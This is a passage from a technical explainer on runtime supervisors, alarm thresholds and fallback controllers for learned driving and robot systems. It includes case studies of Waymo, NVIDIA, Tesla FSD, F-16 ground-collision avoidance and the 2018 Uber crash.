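Suppose the supervisor, using its distance checks and scores together, catches 99 percent of the learned driver's dangerous errors in time, and the fallback controller then works in 99.9 percent of cases. These figures are illustrative, like all the others for the shuttle. With one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, the remaining rate is

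10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

This rate is about 180 times the 6 × 10⁻⁸ the budget allows. Most of it comes from errors the supervisor misses, so a perfect fallback controller would only lower the rate to 10⁻⁵. A perfect supervisor with the same fallback controller would lower it to 10⁻⁶, still about 17 times the budget.

The engineers could lower the threshold to catch more errors. Suppose the supervisor checks the score once a second and, at the lower threshold, 0.1 percent of checks raise a false alarm. An hour has 3,600 checks, so the shuttle makes 3.6 needless stops an hour. The learned driver makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, so about one alarm in 3,600 is real.

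A sudden stop can throw passengers to the floor, and a van behind may run into the shuttle. If each needless stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming someone, 3.6 stops an hour would add 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour. False alarms alone would then cause harm at 360 times the target rate for the whole shuttle. To keep their contribution to a tenth of that target, the shuttle could make only one needless stop in 1,000 hours, or one false alarm in 3.6 million checks.

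Slowing down is gentler than stopping, but it may not be gentle enough. Even if each needless slowdown had only a 1 in 10 million chance of causing harm, 3.6 of them an hour would exceed the whole target.

### Requiring the score to persist

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several checks in a row, but this delays the response. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, the shuttle has about one second before it must brake. Suppose the supervisor now checks ten times a second and takes 0.1 seconds to calculate each score, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. Up to another 0.1 seconds can pass before the first check. As before, 0.1 percent of checks produce a score above the threshold by mistake.

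| Checks required in a row | Longest delay before the brakes act | Needless stops per hour if checks are independent | Needless stops per hour if false alarms last a second on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 36 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 s | 0.00004 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 s | almost 0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.1 s | almost 0 | 1.9 |

Glare that raises the score in one image will probably raise it in the next, so the checks are not independent. If they were, requiring three in a row would practically eliminate false alarms. In the last column, requiring seven in a row only halves the number of needless stops, and it delays the brakes so long that the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 7 km/h.

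### The last moment to switch

An alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. If a detector flags 99 percent of the learned driver's errors but half of its alarms come when the shuttle can no longer stop in time, its coverage is 49.5 percent. The detector would then cut the shuttle's rate of dangerous failures by only about half.

*RESCUE* (2026) examined this problem for monitors of robot policies. It compared the time of each alarm with the recoverability horizon, the point after which the robot can no longer recover. In the "continue" test condition, every real monitor raised its alarm after this point in more than half of the runs for which both times were defined. The horizon often came early, so a late alarm doesn't always mean that the monitor was slow. The horizon also depends on how much time the robot has to finish the task. Replacing the original deadline with a fresh time budget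 changed the labels of 29 of 55 runs.

Supervisors based on a model of the machine can calculate when they have to switch. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, the supervisor checks the state at regular intervals. It switches to the safe controller if any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe region within the next two intervals. At ten checks a second, the shuttle's supervisor would have to predict the motion 0.2 seconds, or 1.4 metres, ahead.

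*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) expresses the margin as time. The supervisor calculates how much longer the proof of safety will remain valid and switches to the fallback controller when that time is no longer than one check interval. Engineers must verify beforehand that the fallback controller can handle every state in which the switch may happen. The method assumes that switching takes no time, but if the shuttle's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the next check is 0.1 seconds away, its supervisor has to switch when 0.4 seconds remain.

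*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) shows how software can automatically generate two proofs that engineers need: one that the supervisor checks often enough, and one that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a set time.

Switching to the recovery controller at the last possible moment may require hard braking, so an earlier switch may be better. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses the switching time by weighing how recoverable the state is, how much the recovery controller would improve on the current one, and how abrupt the handover would be. It rules out any time after the system has lost its safety certificate, even if the system would later return to the certified region.

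These calculations need a model of the danger. The shuttle's supervisor can calculate how long it has before it must brake for a pedestrian the lidar has measured. But if an out-of-distribution score rises because something in the image looks strange, the supervisor may be unable to determine what the object is, where it is or how much time is left.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can choose a threshold by trial and error, but they then have little idea how often it will fail. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses recorded examples to set a threshold with a stated error rate. To miss at most 5 percent of perception failures, engineers could proceed as follows:

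1. They record 99 perception failures and the score at the time of each one.
2. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the fifth lowest.
3. If the next failure arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold in five of them, so the chance of a miss is 5 percent.

This works for any network and any score. If the score is poor, the threshold still achieves the stated miss rate but causes many false alarms. The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 failures that the engineers might have recorded, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5 percent of failures.

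The method needs a lot of data to support very low miss rates. The shuttle's supervisor is allowed to miss at most 5 in 100,000 dangerous errors. Even with the threshold at the lowest recorded score, the engineers would need 19,999 recorded errors to support that figure. If each shuttle made one error every 1,000 hours, a hundred shuttles would take about 67 years to produce that many, and the engineers could not retrain the learned driver in the meantime.

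#### Many checks in one drive

A supervisor also checks the score thousands of times during a drive, and these scores are not independent. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, avoid this difficulty by using only the first perception failure in each run. Each run then supplies at most one example, and separate runs can be independent. If the engineers have recorded m such failures and choose a risk tolerance δ, the probability of missing a failure is at most

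δ + 1/(m + 1) + D.

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the recorded conditions and its probability under the actual conditions. With 99 recorded failures and a δ of 4 percent, the limit is 5 percent if nothing has changed and 15 percent if D is 0.1. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can tightly bound D without further assumptions. The term shows how a change in conditions weakens the guarantee, but the shuttle's engineers couldn't calculate its value for a new kind of fog.

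#### Limiting false alarms instead

Robot failures can be hard to collect, so developers often calibrate the alarm threshold on successful runs and limit the false-alarm rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run, because a normal score may be higher while a robot grasps an object than while it approaches one. The method estimates the usual course of the score from one group of successful runs, then uses a second group to set how far the score may rise above that course before the monitor raises an alarm. This limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm but does not limit missed failures.

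A per-run limit also has to be converted into hours. A 5 percent limit allows the shuttle one needless stop every 200 hours if a run is a ten-hour shift, but one every 3.3 hours if a run is a ten-minute trip.

All of this assumes that the calibration and later runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. A new task or a retrained policy can break this assumption. *RESCUE* reports a test of a detector similar to SAFE, with its threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate on validation data. The rate in the test was 26.5 percent. The detector still ranked failures well, so good ranking does not show that a threshold will transfer.

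Another option is to adjust the threshold during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* presents a method that changes its switching rule according to observed errors in its safety predictions, and limits the long-run error rate. This would help the shuttle adapt to a gradual change of season. It would be less useful in the first minute of a sudden hailstorm, when a single error could injure somebody before the threshold has moved. The method also works only if the supervisor detects its errors.

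### Handing control back

After switching to the fallback, the supervisor needs a rule for returning control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes between unlatched and latched designs. An unlatched supervisor returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the switch disappears. A latched supervisor waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular machine position or approval from a human operator. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

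Without a latch, the shuttle might brake for a strange object, lose sight of it as the front of the vehicle dips, accelerate, and then brake again. *SOTER* avoids this switching by returning control only inside a smaller, "safer" part of the safe region, much like the pendulum's two thresholds. If the trigger is an out-of-distribution score, the shuttle's engineers could require the score to stay low for ten seconds before control returns. But the score may fall just because the shuttle has stopped and its view is no longer changing, so they might also require the lidar to show a clear road.

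Latching for too long is also risky, because it can deny a learned controller the time it needs to adapt to a fault, such as a spacecraft's thrusters starting to push in the wrong direction. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) found that a safety shield that latches into a holding mode can suppress even a capable controller. Shojaei replaced the latching rule with a recovery deadline calibrated by conformal prediction. In simulation, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

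Engineers can calculate such a deadline much as they calculate a threshold. If they record how long the controller took in 99 successful recoveries and set the deadline at the 95th shortest time, the supervisor has a 5 percent chance of needlessly interrupting a further recovery that would have succeeded under the same conditions. The deadline also has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. A calibrated deadline of 12 seconds is too late if the spacecraft loses power after 8.

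Somebody also has to find out what happened before the shuttle restarts. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to alerts before deployment, including the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct its cause. If the shuttle drove on after each stop without an investigation, the same reflection could stop it every evening.

### What each fallback needs

A fallback is useful only if whatever it depends on still works after the learned driver has failed.

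| Fallback | What must still work | Where it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and sense again | Sensors, and perception that improves at close range | A covered lens, or an object missing from the training data |
| Cautious learned policy | Perception, planning and most of the driving software | An error shared with the normal policy |
| Classical controller | Measurements of the state and an accurate model | A fault that the model omits |
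| Stop | Brakes, power and usually steering | A dangerous place to stand |
| Human operator | Cameras, a radio link and an available person | A hazard only seconds away |

Slowing down can resolve the uncertainty. In the National Academies' example, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow its vision system to recognize the object. The National Academies contrast this with traditional safety engineering, which tries to remove as much uncertainty as possible. For the shuttle, slowing from 25 to 10 km/h also shortens the braking distance from 8 metres to 1.3 metres. But a network that confidently classifies a child in a costume as litter may still do so at close range.

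A cautious fallback policy might keep larger gaps and avoid overtaking. It can continue the journey, so false alarms are less disruptive, but it needs nearly everything the normal driving policy needs. It may also miss the same people if developers trained both policies on the same images, and larger gaps don't help with a person it hasn't detected.

Classical controllers are easier to analyse, but they are not always better at handling faults. In Shojaei's spacecraft simulation, a conventional controller without information about the fault recovered from none of the actuator faults. The learned controller recovered from 97.8 percent of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 percent of those that changed its strength. The best adaptive classical controller recovered from 55 percent of the strength faults. However, the learned controller had trained on this range of faults,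 and a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67 percent of faults outside it. Which controller is safer therefore depends on the fault that caused the switch.

Stopping requires less knowledge of the surroundings than the other fallbacks, at least if the road is clear and the shuttle brakes in a straight line. A human operator can understand situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but needs time to look at the images. If that takes ten seconds, the shuttle covers 69 metres at 25 km/h. An operator is therefore more useful for deciding what a stopped shuttle should do next than for preventing a collision.

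### Keeping a fallback within reach

A drone that loses its vision over a busy road can't simply land. Sinha and colleagues developed fallback-safe model predictive control for such cases. In ordinary model predictive control, a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. Their version makes two plans at every step. One is for the task, and the other leads to a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can remain safe without its learned perception. A drone on the ground in a field is in such a set because it doesn't need an obstacle detector to avoid mid-air collisions.

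Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan. Black-Box Simplex also stores a safe plan, but the stored plan here must work with less information because the machine may no longer have a reliable position estimate. The plan can use only measurements that do not come from the learned component, such as speed, and the proof assumes that these stay accurate.

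Engineers also have to choose how much perception error the normal controller tolerates. If it tolerates more, the machine has to keep larger margins all the time, and if it tolerates less, the monitor has to trigger the fallback more often.

In one simulation, a drone's vision failed as it was about to land. Its fallback plan took it up into open space, while a drone whose controller had only one plan crashed. In another, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It slowed down, kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it had found a plan to reach the far side, and then crossed. A drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed came down on the road. In both simulations the fallback-safe drone had a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

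Sinha and colleagues then tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft that taxied down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In the tests, rain or snow could set in during a run. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

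They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed perception failures stayed below the calculated limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80 percent of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed, so less than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary in hindsight.

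This is a strong result for so few calibration runs, and it shows that calibrating a monitor takes far less data than retraining a network. But the calibration and test runs came from the same mixture of simulated weather, so the term D in the limit was zero. The simulator also supplied the aircraft's true position during calibration, while a shuttle on a real street would have to get its true position from other instruments. And a 5 percent chance of missing a failure is a thousand times what the shuttle's supervisor is allowed.

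### Time for a slower decision

Many unusual sights are harmless, and the right response depends on what they are. A language model may be able to tell a burning roof from a newly painted one, but it takes time to answer. AESOP, which Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) present in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combines a fast alarm with this slower judgement:

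1. The fast monitor compares a description of the scene with descriptions from normal operation. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than 95 percent of them.
2. The alarm starts a large language model, which assesses the danger.
3. While the model is working, the robot follows the first part of its recovery plans. These plans are identical up to the latest time at which the answer may arrive, so they all remain possible.
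4. The model decides whether the robot should continue normally or follow one of the plans to its recovery region.

The robot usually slows down during the third step to keep options it would otherwise lose. It resumes normal operation if the model classifies the object as harmless, whereas the earlier fallback-safe controller could not switch back after a fault.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone in 500 scenarios and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer.

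| Planning method | Drone reached the chosen recovery region |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan after the danger is detected | 15 percent |
| Keeps recovery plans but ignores the model's delay | 23 percent |
| AESOP | 100 percent |

The large difference between the last two rows comes from accounting for the delay. The 100 percent figure measures only whether the drone reached the region the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test using written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

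The assumed delay was also optimistic for some models. In the researchers' measurements for their real drone, GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene, while the small model behind the fast alarm took 0.03 seconds. Newer models may answer faster, but the guarantee holds only if the answer arrives before the limit. The shuttle would travel 131 metres in 19 seconds at full speed. It could stop after 2.3 seconds and wait for the answer, but then every false alarm would again cause a stop.

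FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, does its slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal operation, models that process images and text occasionally anticipate what might go wrong and identify places the robot could retreat to. When a monitor triggers the fallback, the system quickly plans a path to one of these places, avoiding areas it infers to be unsafe. For the shuttle, it might note an empty lay-by and a crowd outside the hospital entrance, then steer for the lay-by if the learned driver fails.

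Ganai and colleagues say that judging stopping places during the journey eliminates the need for hard-coded fallbacks and human safety interventions. This is an advantage, because an engineer who writes "stop in the nearest lay-by" can't foresee a market stall there. But a place that was empty a minute ago may since have filled with people. The fallback also depends on learned models to recognize dangers, so its reliability is hard to establish for the same reasons as the learned driver's.

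### When the fallback fails

Stopping leads to a minimal risk condition only if the place is suitable. The European Commission's definition refers to reducing the risk of a crash, but a shuttle stopped behind a blind bend may increase that risk, and one stopped at the hospital's ambulance entrance may block it. If the supervisor treats such stretches like a railway crossing, where the shuttle must not stop, the fallback has to steer and keep moving for longer to clear them, which requires more parts to work. The fallback's success rate, assumed to be 99.9 percent, therefore cannot be the same along the whole route.

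The fallback may also rely on whatever misled the learned driver. If mud covers the lidar, both the learned driver and a fallback that steers to the kerb may fail to detect a cyclist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of such common-cause failures in *Towards Safe World Models*, for systems whose learned parts use shared representations and data to predict the future and choose actions. They also describe how a robot may lose track of a hidden obstacle, plan a path through it and react too late to stop. Braking in a straight line doesn't depend on the lidar, but it can't move the shuttle out of traffic.

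Calculations for one vehicle also leave out the rest of the fleet. Suppose a hundred shuttles each need help once in ten hours and an operator takes two minutes per request. On average, the ten requests an hour occupy one operator for 20 minutes. But if the traffic lights fail and all hundred shuttles stop together, the last one waits over three hours for that operator. With ten operators, it would still wait about 18 minutes. This kind of problem affected driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco. Because the requests have a shared cause, their average rate is a poor basis for deciding how many operators to employ.

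## Systems in use and what their failures showed

The driverless taxis that stopped in San Francisco belong to Waymo, whose system combines a large learned driving model with a separate check on the model's plans. Other companies and research groups divide the work differently.

| System | Learned part | What checks it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Perception, prediction and path planning | A separate "AI-based" validation layer | A stop, often with advice from remote staff |
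| Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA software | An end-to-end driving system | A parallel conventional driving system | The conventional system or the driver |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Driving from camera images | A detector of poor visibility, and the driver | The driver |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | None, since it supervises a pilot | A comparison of the predicted path with a terrain map | An automatic pull-up |
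| NASA's runway experiment | Estimates of position and heading from camera images | Written rules | A second network or a conventional fallback |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Predictions of the effects of new settings | Safety limits | The plant's ordinary controls |

### Waymo's validation layer

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described the learned driver as a model with several parts. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other features, so the car can react quickly. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets camera images of rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to take a different route. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. A separate onboard layer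 then verifies the path.

In August 2026, Waymo called this layer both "independent" and "AI-based". The layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. It acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither post explains what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

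The classical argument for a supervisor, including Littlewood and Rushby's version, which multiplies two probabilities, works only if the checker is so simple that engineers have good reason to believe it will never fail in use. Nobody can credibly claim that about a learned checker. Waymo would instead have to show how rarely the driver and the validation layer fail on the same path, which is as hard as it is for any two learned channels.

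Even so, a purely geometric checker can't enforce rules about traffic lights or a police officer's signals, which is a good reason to use AI in the checker.

How much of the classical guarantee remains depends on what the learned part of the checker is allowed to do. A conventional program might reject any path that passes within a metre of an object the lidar has measured. If the learned part can only reject additional paths, its errors can cause needless stops but can't let through a path the conventional program has rejected. If it can also cancel a rejection by classifying the lidar measurement as harmless steam, its errors can put people in danger. Waymo doesn't specify in its two posts which arrangement it uses.

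The layer may also be less "independent" than the word suggests. According to the December post, the decoder that proposes the path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the sensor part of the model leaves a pedestrian off its list of objects, the path and the check may both be based on that incomplete list. As a hypothetical example, the layer might stop 99.9 percent of dangerous paths when the list is right, but none of those that result from a missing object. If a missing object causes 2 percent of dangerous paths, the layer misses about 2.1 percent of all dangerous paths instead of 0.1 percent. A detector that measures obstacles without using the driver's model, like Bansal and colleagues' geometric one, could catch some of the paths the layer misses.

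Waymo's testing has a similar weakness. Its simulator and its "Critic", a program that searches recorded and simulated drives for bad driving, are built on the same foundation model as the driving software. Waymo warns that without a good critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But if the shared model represents wheelchair users poorly, the driving software may misjudge them, the simulator may portray them badly and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo also relies on real driving and human judgement, which can reveal mistakes that the three programs share.

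Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't show how often the validation layer intervenes, how often it intervenes needlessly or how many dangerous paths it misses.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end AI system that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds safety guardrails. According to NVIDIA, the classical stack can plan its own path and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and carrying out the plan.

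The new Mercedes-Benz S-Class uses the same combination, in an architecture that NVIDIA calls "L4-ready". A Level 4 vehicle drives within its design domain without needing a human to take over. NVIDIA is claiming that the architecture could support this, which is not evidence that the car can already do it safely.

Two complete driving systems offer more protection than one if their mistakes differ. A classical system normally plans with hand-written code but often uses neural networks to recognize objects. If the CLA's two systems learned from the same images, they may miss the same people. Engineers also have to decide what the car does when the systems propose different paths. Always choosing the more cautious path could leave the car stuck behind a parked van. Kani doesn't explain how the software resolves such conflicts.

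Outside organizations have assessed several parts of this design:

| Assessor | What it assessed |
|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, a European vehicle safety programme | Crash protection and driver assistance, including emergency braking |
| TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company | NVIDIA's cybersecurity process |
| TÜV Rheinland, another German inspection company | The driving software, against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems |

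The CLA achieved the highest overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP tested in 2025. This is independent evidence that the car performs well in standard tests, but those tests cover far too few situations to show that its failure rate is very low. Kani also reports that NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262. That conformity applies to the software the network runs on and doesn't show how well the network drives.

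NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes inspections by the company's own laboratory, which checks that partners have integrated NVIDIA's safety elements correctly. The laboratory may find carmakers' mistakes, but it isn't an independent check on NVIDIA. A buyer would learn more from knowing what share of the end-to-end system's dangerous errors the classical system catches, but none of these assessments provides that figure.

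### The dispute over single end-to-end systems

Some developers, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, want one network to do all the driving, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The companies say such networks are capable of humanlike reasoning.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Even the best AI models make things up, he argued, and a car can't reload an answer the way a chatbot user can.

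Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the opposite view in posts quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. He also explained why Tesla had turned off its radar: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares the useful information in a signal with random disturbance.

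The comparison with people shows at most that sight can be enough to drive as well as a human. It doesn't show how often a particular network fails, and people also crash in fog and glare. The point about sensor noise is a more serious engineering argument. If a radar often misidentifies a metal bridge as a stopped lorry, a network that relies on it will brake unnecessarily. But a sensor that is too noisy to help with steering might still detect something large that the cameras have missed.

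Musk's argument is about sensors, while Thirumalai's objection to end-to-end systems is about how the software is structured. A single network can use lidar and radar, and a system with many separate modules can rely on cameras alone. Waymo considers cameras, lidar and radar all indispensable and found that visibility was far better when they worked together.

The two sides differ less on software structure than their dispute suggests. Waymo has itself replaced many specialized models with a few large ones, because the old "modular spaghetti" became unmaintainable as the system grew. It also trains the parts of its model together, end to end, so the network can learn which information to pass on, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder, instead of reducing her to a box with a position and speed. But Waymo keeps some readable intermediate results, including objects and the road layout,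 so that other software can check them.

A developer who uses a single network loses these intermediate checks but could still supervise the final path. The Simplex architecture treats the learned controller as a black box, so a separate lidar detector could reject a path through an obstacle whatever kind of network proposed it. Thirumalai's objection therefore applies most strongly to an end-to-end system that drives without a separate check.

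Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a long head start. It considers the debate unsettled. Settling it would require failure rates for both kinds of system on similar roads.

### Ground-collision avoidance

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which supervises a human pilot rather than a machine-learning controller. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up in an emergency, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented, and the Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten of them.

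Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground suits a simple supervisor well, for three reasons that don't apply to driving on a street: the terrain doesn't move, the aircraft measures its own motion directly, and the same manoeuvre works whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument.

The rescues show that the design works in service, but they don't establish its probability of failure on demand. To estimate that, investigators would also have to count the crashes in which the system should have acted and didn't. Even 12 successes with no failures would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

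NASA researchers have formally proved similar designs safe for drones with learned controllers. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. In one example, a drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, the researchers discovered that they had to add the condition that the time between two checks must not exceed the time the drone takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. The proof holds for any learned controller that stays within the assumed speeds. It also assumes that the monitor knows the true distance between the drones. Slagel and colleagues do not try to solve the many practical difficulties of using such monitors in industry.

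### Keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines a learned component that helps an uncrewed aircraft taxi. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. All the tests took place in a flight simulator, and each run down the runway lasted about three minutes.

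He and Schumann had two trained networks. The first had a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the second was more accurate there but made large errors far from the centreline on the other side. Both performed satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller tolerated their errors.

The time of day mattered much more. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. It did well in the morning and even better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m. In the afternoon the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway ahead, and the system effectively stopped working. The noon images were also unlike the training images, so an out-of-distribution score based on brightness alone might have raised an alarm when the network was performing best.

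The supervisor is a program that checks written rules about how the signals change over time:

| Rule | Problem it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| The network's estimates must not jump about or stay frozen | A faulty network or camera |
| An aircraft to the right of the centreline must not keep pointing right for more than about 10 seconds | Leaving the runway |
| The system may run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | Light in which the network fails |
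| If dirt covers certain parts of the lens, the second network must take over | A known weakness of the first network |
| The supervisor must not switch back and forth too often | Rapid alternation between controllers |

The first network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered a few critical places in the image, while the second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. If one network breaks a rule, the supervisor checks whether the other can do the job and switches to a conventional fallback only if neither can. This reduces interruptions, since a dirty lens doesn't have to end the run.

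Several of the rules depend on the network they supervise. The network supplies the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, so if it places a drifting aircraft in the middle of the runway, the rule against leaving the runway won't detect the drift. He and Schumann included satellite navigation to improve the monitoring, but they use it mainly for the starting position and speed and don't treat its measurements as verified.

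The delays also need justification. An aircraft rolling at 10 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees off course drifts about 5 metres in 10 seconds, which may be acceptable on a wide runway. In an earlier version from 2023, He and Schumann allowed a switch to the second network in blurred conditions only if the blur had lasted 10 seconds and that network had not run in the previous 20. The rule prevents rapid switching, but at the same speed the aircraft would roll 100 metres with blurred images before the switch.

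The time limit is a simple check of the operational design domain. It is easy to verify but a poor substitute for detecting the shadow itself, because the shadow's position also depends on the season and the direction of the runway. The limit also allows another half hour of operation after the success rate starts to fall. He and Schumann report success rates and failure conditions in simulation, which helped them choose the rules, but not how many dangerous errors the supervisor missed.

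### Data-centre cooling

Data-centre cooling was an earlier and easier industrial use. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that learned software was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. In 2016, the software had only recommended settings, which human operators applied.

Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect the data centre's energy use, and the software chose settings that saved energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked these settings against the operators' limits before applying them. The software also discarded low-confidence actions, and operators could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

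The cooling plant is close to an ideal case for a supervisor. Thermometers measure the danger directly, and the ordinary controls already ran the plant before anyone added a neural network. A large building also warms slowly, so there may be minutes to correct a bad setting, while the shuttle has about a second to react to a pedestrian.

Google reported energy savings of around 30 percent. DeepMind later tested a similar controller with the equipment maker Trane in two commercial buildings and reported savings of 9 and 13 percent. These company figures measure efficiency and do not include a rate of dangerous failures.

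### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or as moving along the neighbouring lane. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

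About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops, and this delay used up most of the remaining time. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked immediately at an assumed 7 metres per second squared, it could have slowed from about 43 to under 20 miles an hour. The delay had the same purpose as requiring an alarm score to persist.

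The sensors detected an obstacle in good time, but the prediction of the pedestrian's path and the switch to braking both failed. The human fallback also failed, because the operator was looking at a phone. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have provided the one independent protection, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

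### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone and added a system meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and to warn the driver.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost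 track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A last-moment warning is of little use to a driver. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 47 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and another 70 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs a warning nearly four seconds before the car would reach it.

The main failure was that the system recognized poor visibility too late or not at all. Late warnings left the human fallback with less time to respond. Tesla's driving software and its visibility check were probably not very independent either, because both depend on cameras. Low sun that hides a lorry from the driving network can also make it harder for the check to detect how much of the scene is missing.

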